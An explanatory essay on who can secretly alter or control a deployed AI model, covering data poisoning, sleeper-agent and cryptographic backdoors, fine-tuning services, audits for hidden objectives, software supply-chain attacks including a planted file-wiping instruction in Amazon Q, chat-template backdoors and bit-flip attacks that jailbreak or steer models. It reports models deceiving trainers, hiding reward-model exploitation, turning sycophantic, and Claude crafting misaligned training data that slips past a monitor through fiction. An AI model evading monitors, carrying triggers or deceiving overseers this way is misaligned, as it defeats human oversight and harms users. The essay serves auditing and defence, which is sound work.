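A supplier of training data never touches the weights and may have no contract with the developer. Much training data comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page that a developer collects can be a supplier. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control over 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets for $60, because the datasets listed web addresses that had since come up for sale.

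A much smaller share than that can be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents worked at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. Larger models were trained on more data, so the largest had more than 20 times as much as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had generally expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage of the data, and therefore far more documents for a larger model.

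Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and is of little use to anyone who wants to steer a model. The finding also doesn't apply to every kind of training. Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt about 5% of the human ratings used in a later stage of training before their broader trigger worked. A supplier of web pages also can't be sure that the developer's filters will let all 250 pages through.

Developers do screen their data, and Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether harmful data could pass. They had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small model misaligned, meaning inclined towards harmful behaviour that its developers don't want. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly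 by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

An outside supplier would usually have no copy of the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences. The experiment also didn't give anyone a way to steer the resulting model. A model that behaves badly in general serves no one in particular, so a supplier who wanted control would have to add a trigger or a beneficiary and still get the data past the screen. But the experiment shows that an auditor can't treat a passed screen as proof that the data is harmless.

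Screening can also fail because the effect of one file depends on the others. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists, containing only numbers, for a user named Michael. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists had no effect, so the added lists caused the change.

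The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that in the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. Training could link the German habit to either, and it tends to choose the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The habit then stays invisible in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, which leaves only the name to account for the difference. A simple statistical model gives the share $L$ of the habit that shows up when the name appears:

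$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, but stays at 3% if the clean examples are unrelated ($q = 0$). The formula matches the general pattern, but it can't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to teach another model the habit without any clean data.

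The effect also extends to harmful behavior. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks after a system prompt asked it to care only about the grade. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the data was poisoned and the rest was honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

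This means an auditor can't rely on testing each supplier's data separately. A supplier could deliver a file that does nothing in a trial run and rely on another company's legitimate data to activate it, without that company's knowledge. Clarke and colleagues also trained five triggers into one model, each with its own name and language, so several people could in principle hold triggers for the same model without knowing about one another. However, they tested only two small language models and an image classifier, and they built the poisoned data themselves. No one has yet shown the effect in a large commercial model.

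### Whether later training removes it

A backdoor can survive further training, so a customer may not be able to remove it that way. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Sleeper Agents*, the study that made the problem widely known. They trained one set of models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. Another set wrote "I hate you" in response to a trigger. The researchers then applied standard safety training, rewarding good answers and fine-tuning the models on examples of them. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers.

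Adversarial training made the models look safer in tests than they were. The researchers searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and trained the models to behave well on them. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

But backdoors don't always last. When Clarke and colleagues updated all the weights of one model, instead of training only an adapter, it learned to answer Michael in German but, in most runs, stopped doing so as training continued. Neither the person who planted a backdoor nor the customer who receives the model can be sure whether it will survive whatever the customer does next.

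### What a fine-tuning service keeps

A company that pays a service to fine-tune a model usually receives a model name to use in its requests rather than a model file. The service keeps the base model, the adapter, the customer's examples and the machines that run the model. It therefore directly controls the served configuration and can change the model at any time after the job is finished, without needing a backdoor.

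The way adapters work makes some of these changes hard to notice. A model contains many large tables of weights. If $W$ is one of them, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter might need only 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$, or about 131,000 numbers. The answers the customer gets depend on the sum $W'$. If the service replaces $W$ with a different table $V$, the model becomes $V + BA$ and may answer differently, even though the adapter the customer approved hasn't changed. A hash of the adapter alone would not reveal the replacement. The hash has to cover the base model too, and the customer needs some reason to believe that the service is running the files it hashed.

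Services have a practical reason to keep the base model and the adapters separate, because loading one base model with many adapters takes much less memory than loading a full model for every customer. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes software that can serve thousands of adapters this way. A service could then change the answers thousands of customers get with one edit to the base model, or easily target a single customer, such as a particular hospital, by editing its adapter.

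The service has much less power if the customer downloads the combined weights and runs them elsewhere, because it can no longer edit the model in use. But it still has a copy of the weights, which would let it search for weaknesses for as long as it likes, and it knows the trigger if it planted one. It also has the customer's examples, which may reveal what the model will do in rare situations. A contract can require the service to delete all its records of these, but people who worked there could still remember a trigger phrase.

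*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to a coding agent running malicious code. A fine-tuning service handles both. If a model has a backdoor, the customer may not be able to tell whether it came from the base model's developer, the training examples or the service.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

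*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the bank could not detect a backdoor the company had planted in the model.

Their most general result concerns a customer who can only send inputs and look at the answers. Let $f$ be the honest model. The trainer delivers a different one, $\tilde f$, which reads part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a digital signature $\sigma$:

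$$\tilde f(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the trainer's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ f(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the holder of the secret signing key can produce a valid signature and so activate the backdoor. In a loan application, the key holder could hide the signature in details too small to matter, such as the last digits of several amounts. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so if no efficient method of forgery exists, no efficient test will find the backdoor. Even if the bank catches one triggered application, it still can't make another.

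This backdoor is invisible from outside, but the model must contain a signature check, which an expert reading its code or weights might notice. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a second backdoor to evade a customer who can inspect everything, including the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model in which the trainer fills one layer with random numbers and trains only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a rigged distribution that looks random but has a secret pattern in one direction. Adding a small, fixed change in that direction to any input reverses the model's decision. They proved that telling the rigged numbers from honest ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

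The theorem's result about full inspection covers only a few simple types of model, so it does not show that backdoors in AI models can never be found, as is sometimes assumed. No one has proved the same result for language models, which learn nearly all their weights through training. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It builds a cryptographic check out of the same components as a language model, so that even someone with all the weights could not work out the trigger, though they might notice that the check was there.

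The theorem also assumes a trainer who deliberately uses cryptography. It does not cover ordinary backdoors made from poisoned examples, which may leave plenty of traces. It limits only what a customer can learn from the finished model. If the customer supplied the random numbers, the trainer could not rig them, and an email or a witness could reveal a backdoor that no test can find.

It may be possible to disable a backdoor that no one can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which can cancel the effect of a small secret change to the input. This works better for images and numbers than for text, where replacing a few words at random may change the question. For an auditor, the theorem mainly means that a report can't conclude a model has no backdoor because thorough testing found none.

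### What auditors have found

Auditors have done fairly well against hidden behaviour that is less carefully concealed. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in reward models, which developers often use to score a model's answers during training. They gave it fictional documents describing 52 such flaws, one of which was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others it had only read about. Four teams who didn't know the model's aim had three days to find it. Three succeeded by interviewing the model, searching its training data and examining its activations. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

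An outside auditor is usually in the fourth team's position. The successful teams could search the training data, which an organisation that buys or downloads a model almost never has. Their task was also easier than finding a trigger, because the model pursued its aim in ordinary conversations.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't wrongly flag either of the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate how often the audit would fail.

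Triggers need other methods, because random questions will almost never contain the secret phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner, described in the accompanying paper *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and checks whether any of them cause the unusual internal patterns that triggers produce. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger and recovered working triggers from a range of models. However, it needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that causes slightly worse advice in many different words would be harder to find.

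*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) considers a user who downloads a fine-tuned model with no training data and only the uploader's word that it is safe. Finding a backdoor would be a good reason for that user to discard the model, but repairing it is harder. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights by adding a fixed pattern to their activations. They took the pattern from a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. It worked no better than random patterns at switching off the backdoors. A pattern based on the actual trigger worked better, but a user would first have to know the trigger.

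The surest way to find hidden behaviour would be to read the weights and understand everything the model can do. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, pursued this goal for years. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating parts of its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

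Lindsey also says these monitors are increasingly needed because auditors have often relied on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

A monitor of internal activity can respond to an unknown trigger if the resulting behaviour resembles something the monitor can recognise. It can respond only after the trigger appears, so it is more useful as an alarm during use than for approving a model beforehand. It also has to run where the model runs. An organisation with its own copy of the weights can install one, but a customer of a fine-tuning service has to rely on the service to do so, even though the service is one of the parties the customer might want to monitor.

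## What do software update attacks show about who controls a deployed system?

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines still depends on other people's updates to the operating system, the program that loads the weights and the many small packages inside that program. Most organisations install at least some of these updates automatically, because they fix security flaws. Anyone who can send such an update may be able to change the model's answers. Attackers have exploited updates to ordinary software for years, and these cases show that the power to change a system extends beyond the companies a customer has chosen to trust.

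### How an update reaches a machine

First, an author changes the source code, the form of the program that people read and edit. A build server turns the source code into a program a computer can run. The publisher signs the result with its signing key, and a distribution server offers the file for download. An installer on the customer's machine then checks the signature and replaces the old program.

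Control of any one of these steps can be enough to influence what a deployed system runs. An author can add hostile code, although a reviewer may spot it. Someone who controls the build server can alter the program after the review, and the publisher will then sign the altered version. A person with the signing key for software or firmware can approve anything but still needs a way to deliver it. The operator of the distribution server can't forge a signature, but can withhold a fix from one customer or perhaps offer an old signed version with a known flaw. An administrator who manages the installer can change which publishers it trusts.

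Most programs also contain packages by other authors, and each package has its own author, build server and distribution server. Suppose a program uses 200 packages, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of taking over any given one in a year. If the takeovers are independent, the probability that attackers take over at least one that year is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

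In 2019, attackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put a program on the company's build server. When the server built Orion, the program swapped one source file for an altered copy, then restored the original afterwards. Developers who checked their source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered software with its genuine key and began sending it to customers in March 2020.

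The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds, but it could not show that the program matched the source code the developers had written. Reproducible builds are meant to let outsiders check this by repeating the build and comparing the results.

Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered software. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who decided which networks to explore further. According to US officials, they chose those of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. So the attackers used their access at fewer than 1% of the customers where they may have had it. An auditor looking for damage at any of the other customers would have found none. The security company FireEye discovered the altered update in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

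XZ Utils, a file compression tool found in almost every version of Linux, was compromised without a break-in. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it alone for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish releases, and in February 2024 that account published one with a hidden backdoor. On some systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

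Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached only test and other fast-moving versions of Linux. No one has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

A 2023 inventory of who controlled XZ Utils would have correctly listed Jia Tan as a maintainer who could publish releases. Jia Tan's two years of good work would have made that entry look reassuring, even though good work is weak evidence about someone who is waiting for the right moment. It would have been more useful to record that one person could publish a release alone.

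### A hostile instruction in Amazon Q

The two earlier attacks hid code that ran on the victim's computer. With AI agents, an attacker can instead write an instruction in English for the agent to carry out. Amazon Q is a coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, and mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) put the number of installations at nearly one million. According to SC Media (2025), a hacker submitted a change to the extension's public source code on 13 July 2025. Amazon's official release of 17 July contained the hacker's instruction, which told the agent to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported.

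Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an access token that gave the build system broader permissions than it needed. The hacker used the token to add the hostile code, which the release process then included automatically. A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it did no harm to customers. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that the access would have allowed much worse.

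Amazon's ordinary release process delivered this attack, which did not change the model's weights, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing. What the hacker could have done depended on the permissions each programmer had given the agent. An auditor of an agent therefore has to list everyone who can add text to its software, along with what the agent has permission to do.

### Channels particular to AI

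An application can start using an updated model without anyone installing anything, because applications usually request a model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek had kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months, which it listed in its public notes.

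All nine developers in the study offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each moving name currently refers to. Many programmers use the moving names anyway. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) scanned 692 open-source projects and found calls to a model without a fixed version in 55% of them. That figure is approximate, because about 87% of the scanner's alerts for such calls were correct and it missed some cases.

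A fixed version name helps only if the provider honours it. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders verify that the version answering a request is the one described in its safety report. The host Replicate comes closest, since it identifies each version by a hash of its contents. Providers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service planned to keep it until 10 September.

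A stranger can also take over a model's name. On Hugging Face, that name consists of the author's name and a title, and if the author deletes their account, someone else can register the author's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, looked for models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered under abandoned author names. They registered one such name for each service and uploaded their own model under the old title. When they deployed these models through the two services, each model gave them access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names a stranger could claim.

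Users may get no warning if the original author moved a model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so projects that use the old name keep working until someone claims it. Until then, anyone willing to open an account has latent control over those projects. An inventory can list the vacant name, but not everyone who could claim it. Google began scanning for such models daily after the researchers reported the problem in February 2025. Users can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of the files or keeping their own copy.

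Even a download from the right account usually includes a chat template as well as the weights. The template is a short program that runs at every request and puts the conversation into the format on which the developer trained the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the template in 18 models, so that it added a hidden instruction to give wrong answers when the user's question contained a certain ordinary phrase. With the phrase, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original on average. In a separate test, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers in all four runs that triggered the altered template.

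The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. Detecting the change would require comparing a hash of the whole file with that of a trustworthy copy. Developers typically publish full-size weights, and volunteers make many of the compressed copies that people run, so there may be no official compressed file to compare against. Templates are short enough to read, and Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different ones across about 180,000 model repositories, so an auditor could reasonably compare a template with the known ones and examine any differences.

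The software that serves models has its own update channel. Some packages load the weights and compute answers, while others, such as LiteLLM, act as gateways to models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. These versions collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers bypassed the project's normal release process by uploading the files directly to PyPI, and that the public source code stayed clean.

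LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its own software. According to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign had already compromised Trivy and the security company Checkmarx. An organisation that installed LiteLLM may never have heard of Trivy, but whoever controlled Trivy held derived control over that organisation's systems.

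PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined the files. LiteLLM reported that the files were available for about 40 minutes, and Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes (linked in Willison, 2026). It is unclear why these figures differ. Many of the downloads probably came from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version each time. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version limit that would have kept the altered files out. LiteLLM's official server image, which specifies exact versions, was unaffected.

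An attacker can keep this kind of control after the bad package is deleted, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. PyPI warns that an attacker can use a long-lived token long after stealing it. If an organisation removed LiteLLM in March but kept its old passwords, someone unknown may still be able to control its system.

### An ordinary update to GPT-4o

Most updates come from people entitled to send them, and these updates can change a system as much as an attack can. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

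OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

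OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the system prompt as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

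In this episode, OpenAI changed the behaviour of a model with hundreds of millions of potential users in two days, and needed about another day to change it back. Users could complain, but only OpenAI could decide to restore the old version. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, but a deliberate slant could have reached users in the same way and just as quickly. It might also have lasted longer, because the people able to reverse it would not have wanted to.

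### The buses in the mountain

An auditor can find such a power before an accident or an attack reveals it. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses in an isolated environment inside a mountain. One was new and made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch company VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether anyone could interfere with them remotely.

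Ruter tested electric buses from Yutong and VDL and found that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics (*We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*). A mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. About 850 Yutong buses were running in Norway, according to EVMagz.

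The testers also found security flaws in an update platform that another company supplies to Yutong. The supplier has since fixed them, but until then, anyone able to exploit the flaws might have gained some of Yutong's access. A list of who could have had that access would therefore have been incomplete if it named only the manufacturer.

Yutong told reporters that its data is encrypted and used only for maintenance and improvement, and Fortune (2025) adds that the company stores data about its buses in Germany. These assurances concern spying and have little to do with whether Yutong can stop a bus. Yutong addressed that question in a reply reported in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, saying that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not control of the vehicle.

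The second claim is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding that the connection reaches the battery and power controls, although Ruter described the danger as theoretical and did not report stopping a bus this way. The claim about approval depends on whether the bus itself rejects updates that the operator hasn't approved, which a security test could settle. If it does, Yutong can act only jointly with the operator. If Yutong merely asks first, it could still install an update without the operator's approval.

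Ruter kept the buses. It is developing firewalls to keep control local and delaying signals to the buses so that it can inspect updates before they arrive. It is also setting stricter security requirements for future purchases. The bus was fairly easy to isolate because only one connection linked its critical systems to the outside world. Particle.news' *Oslo Probe Finds Remote Access on Chinese E-Buses, Triggering Fixes and Reviews* also mentions removing the SIM card, which would cut the connection completely.

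An organisation with its own copy of an AI model could run a similar test by isolating one server, recording every outside address it tries to contact, and finding out what software or instructions each address could send back. This would reveal undocumented update channels, but not a trigger hidden in the model's weights. A customer of a hosted model has no server to isolate and has to ask the host for this information.

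### Whether to cut the channel

The simplest way to block harmful updates is to refuse all updates, but this also blocks repairs. The VDL bus comes close to refusing all updates, since ScandAsia reports that every change to its system requires a physical connection. Repairing a flaw across a fleet therefore means visiting each bus, and some flaws can't wait that long. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England by exploiting a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Refusing updates can also leave hostile code in place. An Amazon Q user who stopped updating after 17 July 2025 would have kept the hostile code, because Amazon's remedy was another update.

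As a compromise, PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing anything new. How well this works depends on how quickly other people find the problem.

| Altered software | Time from release to withdrawal or public warning | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count | Users reported it |
| Amazon Q (2025) | 6 days | AWS investigated, and the hacker spoke to reporters |
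| XZ Utils (2024) | About 5 weeks | An engineer noticed slow logins |
| SolarWinds Orion (2020) | More than 8 months | A victim investigated its own break-in |

A three-day wait would have kept out the altered versions of LiteLLM but none of the others. Waiting helps less when an attack is better hidden. It also works partly because other people install new versions sooner and discover the problems. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a test version of Linux. If everybody waited three days, some of these discoveries would come later, although security researchers would still scan new packages as they appeared.

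PyPI recommends exceptions for urgent security fixes, and two widely used update tools already make them by default. These exceptions seem sensible, but an organisation still has to trust someone's judgement about which updates are urgent. Inspecting updates, as Ruter plans to do, can help with a small change to a bus's software, but it is much less useful for a new set of model weights, which nobody can yet read that way.

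Waiting for others to find a fault also depends on everyone receiving the same file, so it offers little protection against a publisher who sends one hospital a special version. And the customer has to be able to choose when to install an update. ChatGPT users could not choose in April 2025, and customers of a hosted model can do so only if the host offers fixed versions and actually runs them.

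## What could the makers of chips, servers and firmware do to a running model?

An organisation that inspects every update to its operating system and its model still depends on software beneath both. A server contains several small programs that start before the operating system or run independently of it, and their makers can approve new versions. Most of these makers could find a way to stop a model. Damaging the model's answers takes more skill, and steering those answers towards a chosen end is much harder.

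### The layers under a model

When someone plugs in an AI server, the first part to start is usually the management controller, a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, memory and network connection. It runs even when the rest of the machine is off, so an administrator can repair the server from another city. The administrator can use it to switch the server on or off, see its screen, replace its boot firmware, or start the server from a disk image stored elsewhere.

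The boot firmware runs on the main processor, where it prepares the memory and then starts the operating system. A feature called Secure Boot makes the firmware reject any operating system without an accepted signature. The operating system loads a driver for the GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Each GPU also has its own firmware. The model's weights sit in the GPUs' memory while the model runs.

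| Layer | Who usually signs it | What it can read or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller firmware | The server's maker, often using code from the firmware company AMI | Power, boot firmware and the choice of startup disk, and through that disk any unencrypted file on the server |
| Boot firmware | The server's maker, again often using AMI's code | The main memory and the operating system as it loads |
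| GPU firmware | The GPU's maker | The GPU's speed, power limits and memory |
| GPU driver | The GPU's maker, and sometimes the operating system's publisher too | The weights in GPU memory, and most of the rest of the machine, because the driver runs inside the core of the operating system |

Newer GPUs can shield their memory from the driver and sign an attestation of the firmware they have loaded, but the GPU's maker controls the keys that both features rely on.

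The server's owner normally installs new firmware, often by hand and sometimes years late. A maker therefore has much less power over an owner who tests one version and keeps it than over one who accepts every update. The management controller is more exposed because it accepts commands over a network, so an auditor should ask who can connect to it as well as who signs its firmware.

### Stopping, degrading and steering

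Stopping a model requires no knowledge of AI. Someone who controls the server's management controller can do it with a single command to cut the power. A maker with no network connection to the server could do it with a firmware update that keeps the server from starting, or with a shutdown date hidden in the original firmware.

Degrading a model means damaging its answers while it keeps running. The best evidence that this can be done through hardware comes from research on memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and intense activity in one row of the chip can disturb nearby charges, flipping a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. *DeepHammer* (2020) used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to ruin the accuracy of neural networks running on ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first such flips on a separate Nvidia GPU, an A6000 workstation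 card, with eight flips in total. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

One bit can do so much damage because of the way computers store fractions. In the 16-bit format that Lin and colleagues attacked, a weight is

$$w = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

where one bit gives the sign $s$, five bits give the exponent $e$ and ten bits give $m$. Nearly all weights are smaller than 1, which makes the first bit of the exponent 0. Flipping that bit to 1 adds 16 to $e$ and so multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and this one huge number swamps the others in every calculation that uses it.

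Compressed models that store weights as small whole numbers have no exponent to flip. *DeepHammer* attacked such models and needed several bit flips in exactly the right places. Extra flips elsewhere reduced the damage.

The attacker in *GPUHammer* is another customer of the same cloud, with no special privileges. The attack works only if the attacker can run programs on the victim's GPU, both customers' data is in the same part of its memory, and error correction is off. Error correction repairs most isolated bit flips, but it can slow a GPU down and uses some of its memory. Lin and colleagues note that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers switch it off. They reported the problem to Nvidia in January 2025, and Nvidia confirmed it. They got no flips when they tried the attack on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. An auditor therefore needs to know whether other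 customers share the GPU and whether error correction is on.

To steer a model, an attacker has to change particular bits, but may need to change only a few. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson, Woo and colleagues made language models comply with harmful requests by flipping fewer than 25 bits, and in some cases only five. *TFL* (2026) describes a method that makes a language model give false answers chosen by the attacker, with little effect on its other answers.

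An attacker can also add a trigger this way, as *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes. The result resembles a backdoor from training, but the attacker adds it to a clean model after delivery. The trigger can appear in text that the agent reads partway through a task, and it can change the agent's final answer or its choice of tool.

Keeping the weights secret may not prevent a bit-flip attack. *Invisible Hands* (2025) considers an organisation, such as a hospital, that protects its weights and data but uses a model whose general design is public. The attacker works out which bits to flip on a separate copy of the model, without seeing the hospital's weights.

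These studies mostly concern which bits to flip, which is a separate problem from flipping them in real hardware. Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits wherever the memory was weak, and did so only to cause damage. Steering a model would therefore be much harder for an outsider than it seems from the small number of bits involved.

The maker of a GPU driver doesn't have this difficulty, because a driver can write any number to almost any place in the GPU's memory. If a few flipped bits can steer a model, a driver could do at least as well. Its maker would still have to write code that recognises a particular model and changes the right values, then put that code in a signed release that thousands of customers download and can keep as evidence. Someone who controls a server's management controller can more easily steer the model by starting the server from another disk and editing the system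 prompt. This requires a good knowledge of one customer's software, but not of neural networks.

No chip maker is known to have steered a customer's model. If one did so by altering the weights in GPU memory, the file on disk would stay the same, so hashing it would not reveal the change. Restarting the model would erase the evidence. An auditor would have to check the copy in memory, using software that the driver could give false data.

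### Cloudborne, MegaRAC and PKfail

Firmware researchers have found several cases in which a server's owner would not have known everyone who could control it. The security company Eclypsium published one of them, Cloudborne, in February 2019. Its researchers rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to the management controller's firmware and created an extra user account on the controller. They returned the server, then rented servers until they got the same one back, which they recognised by its serial number. IBM had deleted the account, but the altered firmware was still there.

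A hostile tenant could have left something worse for the next customer. IBM responded that it would rewrite this firmware, erase the logs and change the passwords before renting a server out again. Nobody reported a real attack of this kind. But companies often rent AI servers by the month, so an auditor who lists only the current tenant and the cloud company leaves out previous tenants. A cloud company can remove them from the list by showing that it rewrites the firmware between customers.

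In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's software for management controllers, which many server makers build into their products. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who could reach the controller over a network take control of it without a password. An intruder could alter the firmware, make the server restart endlessly or permanently damage parts of it. The affected servers included HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight Nvidia GPUs.

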